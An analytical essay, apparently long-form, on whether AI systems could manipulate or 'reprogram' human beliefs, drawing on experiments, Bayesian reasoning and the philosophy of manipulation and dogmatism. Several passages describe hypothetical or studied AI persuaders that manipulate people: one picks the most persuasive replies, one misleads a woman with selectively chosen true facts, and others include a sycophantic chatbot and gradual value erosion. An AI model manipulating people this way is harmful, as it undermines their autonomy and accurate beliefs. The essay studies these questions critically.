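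In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, such as a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, and people tended to feel that they were guessing, yet they chose the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time. This happened even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, though the preference was then only slightly stronger than chance, and nobody came to believe that the vase was a cat.

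An experiment on choices found a larger effect. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a network to imitate how people play simple games. They then trained a second network to manipulate the imitation, and let it play against real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might pay a reward. The second network controlled when each square would pay, but had to give both the same number of rewards overall. It got people to choose its preferred square about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The network increased their mistakes by almost a quarter by changing only the order of the symbols.

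This is the closest anyone has come to showing that rehearsal on a rough model works on real people. The machine needed only a model of how people in general respond to rewards, not a copy of any participant. But the participants had no reason to prefer one square over another, no earlier beliefs about the squares and nobody to consult, and the machine controlled every reward they received.

Changing a conviction would be very different. A conviction rests on many other beliefs, and the person holding it can stop, think and ask someone else. None of these experiments used arguments or changed what anyone believed about the world outside the laboratory. They show that human minds have exploitable quirks, but not that these quirks combine into anything that could make a person give up a religion.

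### Putting a probability on a ceiling nobody has seen

No experiment has found the ceiling, so reasoning about it requires assigning probabilities, with lower ones for broader claims. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a future system could change a typical conviction in one adult out of ten, through a year of text conversation, can't consistently give more than 30% to the claim that it could do so in most adults. The probability that it could persuade anyone of anything must be lower still, and should be close to zero.

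Past human failures to persuade give a good estimate of how the next human will do, but a much worse one for a different kind of persuader. Sceptics often also argue that in thousands of years nobody has talked most people out of their convictions. If n independent attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, so a thousand failures would suggest a rate under 0.3%. But this estimate assumes that the next attempt will be like the earlier ones.

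Say someone starts with a credence of 0.2 that the ceiling is high enough for a vastly more capable system to change most adults' convictions by text alone. No human has ever done so. That evidence is certain if the ceiling is low, and still very likely, say 95%, if the ceiling is high but far beyond human reach. By Bayes' rule, the credence falls only from 0.2 to 0.19.

The record is stronger evidence if persuasive power grows gradually with skill. If the ceiling were high, a few exceptional people should then have got at least part of the way there, and the probability of finding none might be only 30%. That would lower the credence in a high ceiling to 0.07. So the argument depends on whether the best human persuaders are noticeably better than ordinary ones at changing convictions. The lack of detectable differences among elite debaters is a hint that they aren't, but it comes from short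 chats about policies on which many people have only loose opinions.

Before 1945, nobody had destroyed a city with a single bomb, but that was almost no evidence about what a bomb that worked on a different principle could do. Believers in superpersuasion can fairly use this comparison to dismiss the historical record, but it isn't evidence for their view. Physicists expected the atomic bomb to work because they had measured fission and calculated how much energy it would release. No one has a comparable theory of how a message could remove a conviction. If the absence of past cases is weak evidence, it should barely change how likely a person thinks superpersuasion is, and those who already thought it unlikely have no reason to think it more likely.

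Experiments could provide better evidence than history does. Researchers could compare weaker and stronger AI systems on beliefs that people hold firmly, give each system the same number of claims, and measure the change again after several months. A high ceiling would become more likely if the stronger systems kept doing better, and a low one would if they all stopped at about the same point.

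## What separates being reasoned with from being reprogrammed?

Measuring how far a system changes a belief doesn't show whether anyone should object to the change. Suppose a woman gives up her religion after a year of conversations with a chatbot. It may have answered her questions honestly until she changed her mind, or it may have exploited her weak points. A survey would record the same change either way. Most people would object only to the second, but philosophers have found it hard to say exactly how the two differ.

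*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and looks for another way to get what he wants. He could make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all these tactics manipulation, so a good definition should cover them without covering ordinary advice.

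### Getting round a person's reason

The simplest idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people think or do without engaging their ability to weigh things up. A message that made people buy Coke by flashing past too quickly to notice would be a clear example, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses reason completely. A threat to sulk works only if Tonya understands it and considers what would happen if she refused.

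Manipulation can even depend on the target's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. The candidate quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he strongly doubts that it is true. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. This seems to be manipulation, yet it would fail with anyone who couldn't reason from a quotation to a shared faith, and from a shared faith to a vote.

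The idea also covers too much, because a belief can be unreflective without being the product of manipulation. A traveller who asks a railway guard for the right platform usually believes the answer without thinking about it. As Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, people often accept what others tell them at face value because the source seems credible, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. People learn most of what they know about history and science in the same way.

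Some philosophers instead think that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator exploits people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. This fits the candidate better, but his voters responded quite well to the reasons they thought they had, and went wrong only because they lacked a fact about him. Anyone who takes this view has to specify whether the relevant reasons are those people are aware of or those they would have if they knew more.

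### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, as Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics*. This definition covers the candidate who quotes Scripture, because he hides his disbelief. It also covers much of what worries people about AI, since a system could adapt its messages to someone's fears without disclosing it.

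However, a child who nags his parents for ice cream hides nothing. Klenk adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still feel drawn to the house.

The definition also depends on whether the persuader's goal, the psychological mechanism or the source of the message has to be hidden. In the experiments with elite debaters, nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to an AI. If a hidden source is enough, the AI manipulated every listener it talked to, including any it convinced with accurate and relevant facts, which is hard to believe.

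Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation ends as soon as someone exposes it, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it. That makes them responsible for stopping manipulation, when the responsibility should fall on the manipulator or whoever regulates the manipulator.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of such ideals. For example, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful.

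The ideals that count are the manipulator's own, just as a liar must believe what he says is false. Oddly, this means that a fanatic who terrifies people about a danger he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating them, while a cynic who gives the same speech is. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which both speakers are manipulating their audience if the danger is imaginary.

Trickery doesn't cover every case of manipulation either. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. The threat can work without giving Carola a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

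Threats like Mark's suggest that manipulation can also be a form of pressure, too weak to count as force but still hard to resist. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor, without ever becoming convinced that it is the best choice. This illustrates why pressure explains changes in behaviour better than changes in belief. It can still affect beliefs indirectly, by keeping people in a conversation they would rather leave or by giving them a motive to find the other side's view reasonable, and the Chinese prisons used it in both ways.

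Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by causing mistakes. A trick causes a mistaken belief or feeling, and pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is convincing. Mark's threat is a reason for doubt, because Carola may judge correctly that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Shlomo Cohen has concluded that manipulation can't be defined exactly and that cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

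### Indifference to the listener's reasons

Klenk shifts attention from what manipulators want to their indifference to whether they give good reasons. A persuader wants to change someone's mind by showing them reasons, while a manipulator will use whatever changes it, which may include good reasons.

Klenk makes this more precise with two conditions. The influencer's method must show the listener reasons, and the influencer would have chosen another method if it didn't. Influence that fails either condition is manipulation. A politician who doesn't care about the environment, but gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it because they win votes, meets only the first condition. He would have used a catchy song instead if it had won more votes.

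This account suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Klenk gives the example of software that tests several versions of a website and automatically keeps the most profitable one, which may have manipulative features that nobody meant to include. The reward model in the levers study worked similarly, picking whichever draft reply it predicted would persuade the listener most. Giving the listener a good reason mattered only as a means of persuasion, so on Klenk's account the conversations were manipulative even when every claim in them was true.

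That may be too harsh. A defence lawyer chooses true and relevant arguments because they help her client, and she would choose others if those helped more. Few people would say that she manipulates the jury. Klenk could reply that she does, but not wrongly, since on this account the context decides whether manipulation is wrong. He also accepts that the account risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative, which would leave no way to separate good uses from bad ones.

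Another problem is that a speaker's indifference doesn't show in the words. An honest environmentalist and the cynical politician could give the same speech, and voters who learned the same things from it would count as manipulated in one case but not the other. That may be a fair judgment of the politician's character, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what happened to their own beliefs.

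### When every fact is true

A persuader that never says anything false is a hard test for all of these accounts. Ruth has no opinion about whether her town should allow an incinerator. Of the 200 relevant facts, 140 suggest that it is safe and 60 suggest that it is dangerous. It is safe, and a rival company knows this, but the company tells a system to convince Ruth that it is dangerous using only true statements. In fourteen minutes, the system gives her 40 of the worrying facts, starting with the most frightening. At three minutes each, checking them would take her two hours, and every check would confirm what she had heard.

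Now suppose that one of the 40 facts is a serious flaw in the filters, which outweighs everything reassuring. The incinerator really is dangerous, and the system belongs to a health charity that sincerely wants Ruth to know it. The system leaves out the reassuring facts only because the charity expects her to give them too much weight. The verdicts differ from account to account:

| What manipulation is | The company's system (false conclusion) | The charity's system (true conclusion) |
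|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because Ruth reasons throughout | No |
| Damaging reason | Yes | Unclear |
| Hidden influence | Yes, because the selection is hidden | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | Only if it makes her think the case is complete |
| Pressure | No, because disagreeing costs her nothing | No |
| Indifference to her reasons | Yes | Probably not |

The company could stop hiding its selection by telling Ruth that she will hear only one side, but she could still end up just as misled. Warning people that an AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably make the conspiracy dialogues less persuasive, although there the AI was arguing for the better-supported side. Even if Ruth took a warning seriously, she couldn't work out in fourteen minutes what 140 missing facts might be.

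The charity's version is harder to judge, because Ruth ends up with a true belief and a good reason for it. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses people who persuade this way. In its example, Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him doubt her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it.

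Breakey calls withholding evidence "rational manipulation" if it meets five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim, and she sincerely thinks the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate evidence that the listener might see as counting against the claim, and she deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

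He argues that such persuasion is normally wrong, even though the persuader is honest about the conclusion. It fails what he calls a "sunlight test", because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it. The persuader also takes over the listener's own decision about what to make of the evidence. The resulting belief is fragile too. If a neighbour later tells Ruth some of the reassuring facts, she will have no answer to them, and she may stop trusting the charity about the filters as well.

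Not all selection is wrong, however. Jurors know that lawyers argue for one side, and Breakey accepts that a persuader with little time may keep to her most important points, though he adds that this excuse gets weaker as a conversation gets longer. The excuse is much weaker for a system that can deliver 40 facts in fourteen minutes than for a human who can manage a dozen. The system could have used a few messages to raise the most reassuring facts and explain why the flaw in the filters outweighs them.

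A persuader doesn't even have to leave anything out. Gorin describes a doctor who doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, and she turns the treatment down. The two statements contain the same information.

Both of Ruth's conversations seem wrong because the system didn't choose the facts in the way she has reason to think it did. She reasons as if she had a fair sample, like the listener who heard only about the coin tosses that landed heads. Speed makes this worse because it leaves her no time to look for what is missing. The charity can say in its defence that its conclusion is true, but that doesn't give her a correct picture of how the system chose the facts.

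### Would it have worked for the opposite conclusion?

Another approach is to examine the method instead of the persuader's motives, by asking whether it would have worked equally well if the persuader had wanted the listener to believe the opposite. If so, its success did not depend on which conclusion the evidence supports.

Ruth's conversations fail this test because the system could easily have picked 40 of the 140 reassuring facts and convinced her that the incinerator was safe. The balance of evidence doesn't matter as long as each side has enough facts to fill the conversation. If Ruth had time for 100 facts, a persuader could still fill the conversation with reassuring facts but would run out of worrying ones after 60. More time therefore makes it harder to argue for the weaker side, provided that the persuader can't invent facts or repeat the same fact in different words.

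Bayes' rule shows why the test matters. If a method convinces 60% of listeners when a claim is true and 60% when it is false, the fact that it has convinced someone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the claim. If it convinces 60% when the claim is true but only 15% when it is false, the ratio is 4. An onlooker who started at 0.5 and knew nothing else should raise their credence to 0.8 on learning that the method had convinced someone.

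Unlike an account based on motives, this test doesn't require anyone to know what a system wants, or whether it wants anything. Researchers can also run it. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, GPT-4o was about equally good at arguing for and against the theories. Requiring it to use accurate claims weakened mainly its case for them, which made the method more sensitive to the truth, but not fully.

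But innocent persuasion can fail the test. A traveller would believe a railway guard who said platform two just as readily as one who said platform three. If the method is "a guard names a platform", it works equally well for either answer, but if it is "an honest guard reports what the timetable shows", it doesn't, because such a guard wouldn't name the wrong platform. The result depends on which description we choose, and the test gives no rule for choosing. A fair discussion of an evenly balanced question would also fail, since a good speaker should do about as well on either side.

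Manipulation can also pass the test. Gorin imagines officials who frighten the public to win support for a security law that increases the officials' power. Fear is much better at winning support for more security than for less, so their method passes, but the difference comes from human psychology rather than the evidence. Flattery is similarly biased towards conclusions that people would like to be true.

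A better version of the test is whether the method would have worked as well for the same conclusion if that conclusion had been false. Frightening people would have worked even if the law were useless, so the officials fail. The honest guard passes, because if the train had left from platform three, he would have said so. This version is harder to apply to a single claim, since nobody can make a true claim false to see what happens. Researchers would have to compare how well a method works across many true and false claims that listeners initially find equally plausible.

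Even the better version of the test misses some of what people call manipulation. In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends that time giving sensible advice and sound arguments to earn the friend's trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. His arguments worked because they were good, so every belief they produced passes the test. Yet if the friend read about the plan in his diary, the friend would feel manipulated, and Gorin thinks the friend would be right.

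Such cases suggest that people who complain of manipulation may be objecting either that the persuader treated them as something to operate or that they would hold their new belief whether or not it were true. The friend has only the first complaint, while someone frightened by a sincere fanatic has only the second. The second matters more to whether a system has overridden someone's mind, because a person can recover from an insult without giving up anything they believe.

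### Whose values are they?

Everything so far concerns one belief at a time. Philosophers who debate free will discuss a much more extreme possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. It means reprogramming all or most of a person's beliefs, desires and values, usually by brain surgery, magic or brainwashing. This is what people fear when they say a system could rewrite someone's mind.

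In an example by Alfred Mele, which Gorin retells, a university dean wants a scholar named Beth to work harder. He hires psychologists who study what drives her, remove the values that hold her back and install a passion for research. In Mele's full version, they copy the new values from Ann, a colleague who developed them herself. Beth and Ann now care about the same things to the same degree, but most people still feel that the values are Ann's own in a way they aren't Beth's.

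On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, this difference disappears. He judges a desire by how the person relates to it now. A smoker who hates his craving for a cigarette is in conflict with himself, whereas someone who wants to help others, and wants to be a person who wants that, fully endorses the desire. Frankfurt thought that anyone who acts on a desire they fully endorse acts freely and responsibly. Beth fully endorses her passion for research, so by this standard it is as much her own as Ann's passion is hers.

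*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) sets out the obvious objection to Frankfurt's view. Suppose neuroscientists use a chip to give a man the desire to rob a shop. To meet Frankfurt's condition for responsibility, they also make him want to have that desire. The man then approves of what he does, but only because they installed the approval too. Frankfurt accepted that if manipulators give someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what the character leads them to do.

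Mele concludes that a value isn't fully someone's own if it came from a process that bypassed their ability to assess and control their values. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that parents and schools instill everyone's earliest values before they can judge them, and it would be strange if this meant that almost nobody's values were their own. But a small child has hardly any capacity to assess values, so there is little to bypass, whereas Beth had that capacity and the psychologists bypassed it.

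On Mele's view, a long conversation is unlikely to count as reprogramming. A system that only talks has to work through what its listener already believes, and the listener can draw on their old values to object at every step. Beth never had that chance. This is probably the clearest difference between the philosophers' cases and anything people have done with words. Conversations can still be harmful, though. The British prisoner who stayed in China after hearing the airmen's false confessions could have used his old values throughout and still reached the conclusion his captors wanted.

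### Manipulators and upbringings

Derk Pereboom used cases of manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible for anything in the sense that would make them deserve blame. His best-known argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), has four cases. In each, a man named Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons and approves of his own motives.

- Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly.
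- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason in this way, and then left him alone.
- His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
- Plum had an ordinary life, but the laws of nature and the distant past fixed everything he would ever do.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible while neuroscientists control his brain. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either, if the laws of nature fixed his behaviour.

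Todd describes two kinds of reply from philosophers who think that people can be responsible even in such a world. A "soft-line" reply is that at least two of the cases in the series differ in an important way. For example, direct control might leave Plum with so little of a continuing mind that he hardly counts as acting. A "hard-line" reply, which Michael McKenna defends, is to accept that the cases are alike and conclude that if it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in his ordinary life, it isn't clear that he lacks it under manipulation either.

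Pereboom's argument is about blame, and a person could be blameless for an action even if the belief behind it was their own. But his cases raise a problem for anyone who thinks that reprogramming has to be deliberate. Todd asks whether nature couldn't do to someone what a manipulator does. A man who drifts into a delusion while talking to a sycophantic chatbot may end up with the same beliefs as a man whom a system deliberately led to them. If only the history of his own reasoning matters, the belief is his own to the same degree in both cases.

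A planner still makes a practical difference. A planner can notice which objections the man raises, prepare answers to them, and try again after a failure. An accidental process doesn't adjust to produce a particular belief. So a planner can bring someone to a belief they would have been very unlikely to reach by accident, even if the belief is no less their own once they have it.

### Changes in the standards themselves

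A person's endorsement of a change is least helpful when the change alters the values they use to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes such changes. In her best-known example, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and they would never go back. But they are judging as vampires, and the person choosing can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like or which of their own values would survive. Paul thinks some real decisions, such as whether to have a child, have the same structure.

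It seems wrong to judge a change in someone's values only by their earlier values or only by their later ones. By the earlier values, someone who dreads parenthood but would be glad of it afterwards should never become a parent. Judging by the later values would permit anything that makes people approve of what happened to them, including what the dean did to Beth.

In Klenk's version of this problem, an AI system changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they come to consider it legitimate to bypass their reason or influence them secretly. A company that surveyed these users would find that hardly any of them felt manipulated. Klenk argues that designers shouldn't simply adjust their definition of manipulation to fit such a survey, although he leaves open how much weight users' opinions should have.

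Asking for the person's approval at every step may not protect them, because small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a woman would rate the importance of family loyalty at 90 out of 100, and a system lowers her rating by one point a week. No single week's change would alarm her, but after a year her rating would be 38, which would have horrified her at the beginning.

In a 2023 article, Farbod Akhlaghi argued for a different kind of protection, a moral right to discover through our own choices who we will become. He argued that others therefore have a duty not to interfere in someone's transformative choice without a strong enough reason. This explains what is wrong with the dean's plan even if Beth is happier afterwards, because the dean decided who she would be.

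The right is harder to apply to someone who only talks. If interference includes giving arguments, a friend who makes a good case against emigrating would need a special justification, which seems too strict. If it doesn't, the right doesn't protect people from a system that argues them into changing how they live. A reasonable middle position is that a friend may offer reasons but shouldn't keep pressing until the other person gives in. By that standard, a system that can keep arguing indefinitely could violate the right without lying.

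Changing someone's standards isn't always an attack on them. A good music teacher changes what her students listen for and how they judge performances. The students probably couldn't convince their younger selves that the change was an improvement. But unlike Beth, they can usually remember what they used to like and explain what they now hear in it. They also remain free to decide that the teacher's taste is pretentious and go back to their old records.

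Whether the changed person could tell which had happened to them is a separate problem. In principle, people the system hasn't influenced can still judge the change by standards it hasn't altered. If a dean reprogrammed one scholar, all her colleagues would still be able to notice, but a system that talks every day to most of the people in a country might leave very few who could.

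## When is it rational to refuse an argument you cannot answer?

A listener who can't tell how a persuader picks its arguments can refuse to be convinced, as people often do. Someone may find no flaw in a salesman's case for a timeshare and still not sign. An argument can look flawless because it is sound, or because its maker is much better at arguing than the listener is at finding mistakes. Refusing is therefore not necessarily stubborn, even though a person who accepts every step of an argument seems bound to accept its conclusion.

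### Being convinced as evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of refusal with a story from his youth. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

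Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now shows him a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness.

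Bayes' rule supports him. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a person as true ones, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells that person nothing. Most arguers fall short of this extreme. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 0.1 in a claim and can't examine the argument except by noticing whether it feels convincing:

| Arguer convinces if the claim is true | Arguer convinces if it is false | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
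|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 95% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| Always | Always | 0.1 | Never happens |

Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true. The 80/20 arguer makes a convincing case for 80 of the true claims and 180 of the false ones, so 31% of its convincing cases are for true claims. The 95/90 arguer makes a convincing case for 95 true claims and 810 false ones, so only 10.5% of its convincing cases are for true claims. The 95/90 arguer is much more persuasive, but its success is almost no evidence that a claim is true, because 10% of the claims were true to begin with. Its failure is stronger evidence. When it fails to make a convincing case, the listener's credence should fall by nearly half, from 10% to about 5%.

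The percentages are hard to know, but Alexander's example of the cranks suggests a way to estimate one of them. If five incompatible theories have each convinced a reader, at least four of the convincing arguments had false conclusions, and the reader can know this without knowing which theory, if any, is true. Few people have tested themselves this way, and a test against human cranks would probably underestimate how often a vastly more capable system could fool them.

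Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and uses this defence only against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks uneducated people should use it far more widely, because otherwise almost anyone could argue them into anything. That last claim is a guess, and it fits poorly with the weak effects of election campaigns, although he could reply that campaigns have little effect because most voters have already learned to ignore clever arguments.

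### What the percentages leave out

In the table, the listener learns only whether the argument feels convincing. A real listener also has the argument and can check parts of it. Suppose the 95/90 arguer relies on a claim the listener can look up. If such claims turn out to be true 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% of the time when it is false, confirming the claim raises the listener's credence from 0.105 to 0.26. A capable persuader could defeat this check by using only true facts, as the company's system did with Ruth.

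Listening to an argument is most reasonable when the argument is a mathematical proof. A reader can check each step separately, and a proof of something false from true axioms must contain at least one bad step. Suppose the reader starts with a credence of 0.1 in the claim and would miss the bad step 2% of the time, even in a proof designed to hide it. If the reader always accepts sound proofs, finding no error gives a likelihood ratio of 50 and should raise that credence to about 0.85. A cleverer persuader might hide its mistakes better, but the reader could ask for a fully formal proof and check it with a simple computer program.

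Most arguments about politics or religion have premises that a listener can doubt. Suppose a valid argument has four premises and the listener gives each a credence of 0.9. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 0.4, so the listener's credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.6. If it is 0.01, the listener's credences are inconsistent and at least one has to change, but logic doesn't determine which. The listener could accept the conclusion, or keep it at 0.01 and lower their average credence in the premises to about 0.75.

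Someone can therefore reasonably reject an argument without knowing which premise is wrong, by becoming a little less sure of each one. But if they have excellent grounds for a credence of 0.99 in each premise, their credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.96. Rejecting it would then be unreasonable, because they would have to doubt premises they have good reason to believe.

A general policy of refusal protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and this is the most serious objection to it. The conspiracy believers who talked with an AI could have dismissed any argument against their theory as a trick, and they would have stayed wrong. Alexander admits that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds like a weird idea to resist. He also thinks that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they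 can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

A law student who commented on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gives an example of someone rightly refusing an argument. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student says nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. But the student thinks Butler was wrong about everything else. Someone who resists most new arguments will occasionally resist a terrible one, so this case is weak evidence that Butler's way of judging was good.

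### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Alexander's reason for refusing depends on a record of being fooled. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to justify ignoring evidence even without such a record. He presented it in a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car.

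Steps that each seem reasonable can lead to the absurd conclusion that a person should ignore all evidence against what she knows. Suppose a woman knows that her car is in the car park. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, and it seems sensible to disregard evidence one knows to be misleading. So she should ignore a reliable colleague who says he saw a car just like hers being towed away. By the same reasoning, she should ignore a phone call from the towing company and the empty space where she parked.

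Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before her colleague spoke, she knew the car was there and could infer that any report to the contrary would be misleading. After hearing such a report, she may no longer know the car is there, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss him. Roy Sorensen developed this into the idea that some knowledge is useless for inference. Beforehand, she knew that if her colleague made such a report, it would be misleading, but hearing the report removes her reason for believing this.

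Suppose she is 99% sure that the car is there, and that her colleague would be 50% likely to tell her it had been towed if it had, and 1% likely if it hadn't. Before he says anything, she can be more than 99% sure that he won't correctly tell her it was towed, mostly because she expects no report at all. Once he does tell her it was towed, she should become only about 66% sure that the car is there, because he is 50 times as likely to say this if it was towed as if it wasn't. She should then go and look.

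Kripke pointed out that this doesn't stop a quick-thinking dogmatist. If she knows now that any report of a towing would be misleading, she could avoid her colleague and switch off her phone so that she never hears the evidence that would have destroyed her knowledge. This version matters most for a person deciding whether to talk to a very persuasive system.

Harman's reply also fails for evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair could dismiss a short run of heads as misleading and still know it is fair, yet dismissing the run seems dogmatic. These errors add up. A person who is 99% sure of a claim and hears ten independent pieces of evidence against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, should end up 94% sure. If they dismiss each piece because it is weak, they stay at 99%.

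The philosopher Rachel Fraser adds that dismissing evidence can make people more confident. For example, the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets and left out some whose values he considered implausible, which made his measurement more precise. Fraser thinks such reasoning is circular. A defender can reply that when most of the evidence fits together, it is reasonable to treat the few pieces that don't fit as mistakes.

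The standard argument against avoiding evidence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He proved in 1967 that a person making a decision can expect to do at least as well by gathering more evidence first, provided that this takes almost no time, effort or money. Bob Beddor used this result in 2019 to argue that planning to avoid counterevidence is irrational, even when one expects it to be misleading.

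But Good's result assumes that people interpret the evidence correctly, and a persuader may be able to prevent this. The listener who heard only about the coin tosses that landed heads would have done better not to listen. A person can therefore have a good reason to avoid a persuader if they expect to misread what it tells them, whether or not they're right. "I know I'm right, so anything it tells me is misleading" isn't a good reason, because the expectation of being misled needs support from something other than the person's conviction, such as the persuader's record with other listeners.

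### Closing one's mind on purpose

Some philosophers accept Kripke's absurd-looking conclusion, at least in part. Jeremy Fantl defended it in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. In his view, being open-minded towards an argument requires a willingness to become less confident if, after spending time on it, one finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense, in three steps:

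- A person can know that something controversial is true even while facing a counterargument they can't fault.
- A person who knows something should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
- The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence.

If all three are right, a person who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing John F. Kennedy shouldn't become less sure after hearing a clever argument that Oswald was following orders. Fantl applies this reasoning to topics as divisive as vaccines, global warming and the existence of God.

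The argument depends mostly on its first step. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends this step by arguing that most people could easily miss the flaw in a clever but misleading argument, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Alexander reasons the same way. Fantl draws the surprising conclusion that amateurs can be harder to refute than experts.

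Suppose an expert and an amateur are both 95% sure of something. The expert would find no flaw in a counterargument 80% of the time if she were wrong, but only 5% of the time if she were right. If she finds no flaw, her confidence should drop to about 54%. The amateur would find no flaw 80% of the time if he were wrong and 70% of the time if he were right, because nearly everything in the field looks plausible to him. If he finds no flaw, his confidence should drop only to about 94%.

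The review argues that this is implausible, because an amateur who sees an expert give up the belief they shared can't reasonably carry on as before. Fantl partly agrees, writing that an amateur may lose his knowledge too if he learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw. The review also argues that being an amateur counts against the original belief as much as against the counterargument, since someone who can't judge arguments about climate science can't judge the ones that convinced him either. In its view, the amateur's belief is protected by good reason to think that most experts see through the counterargument.

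That seems right for technical subjects, but people know some things without relying on experts. Fantl points out that nobody has to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. If a system produced a seemingly perfect argument for torturing a child, the best explanation would be that the argument had a hidden flaw. Almost everyone has better grounds for rejecting the conclusion than for trusting their ability to find flaws in a vastly more capable system's argument.

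The obvious objection is that people often think they know things when they don't. Fantl replies that this doesn't make his principle false. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill a person by relying on it. He concedes that his book says little about how people can tell when they know something. The reply is logically sound, but it leaves the principle much less useful as a defence, because someone with a firm false belief will apply it as confidently as someone with a true one.

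According to the review, Fantl's view also encourages people to acquire knowledge and then avoid anything that could destroy it. Fantl accepts that watching a programme in which many historians deny that George Washington was the first US president would destroy a viewer's knowledge that he was. But a viewer who knew this, and learned that such a programme was about to start, could apparently follow Fantl's principle by changing the channel. Kripke's quick-thinking dogmatist protects his beliefs in the same way, and Fantl has no convincing way to rule this out.

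### Following the argument where it leads

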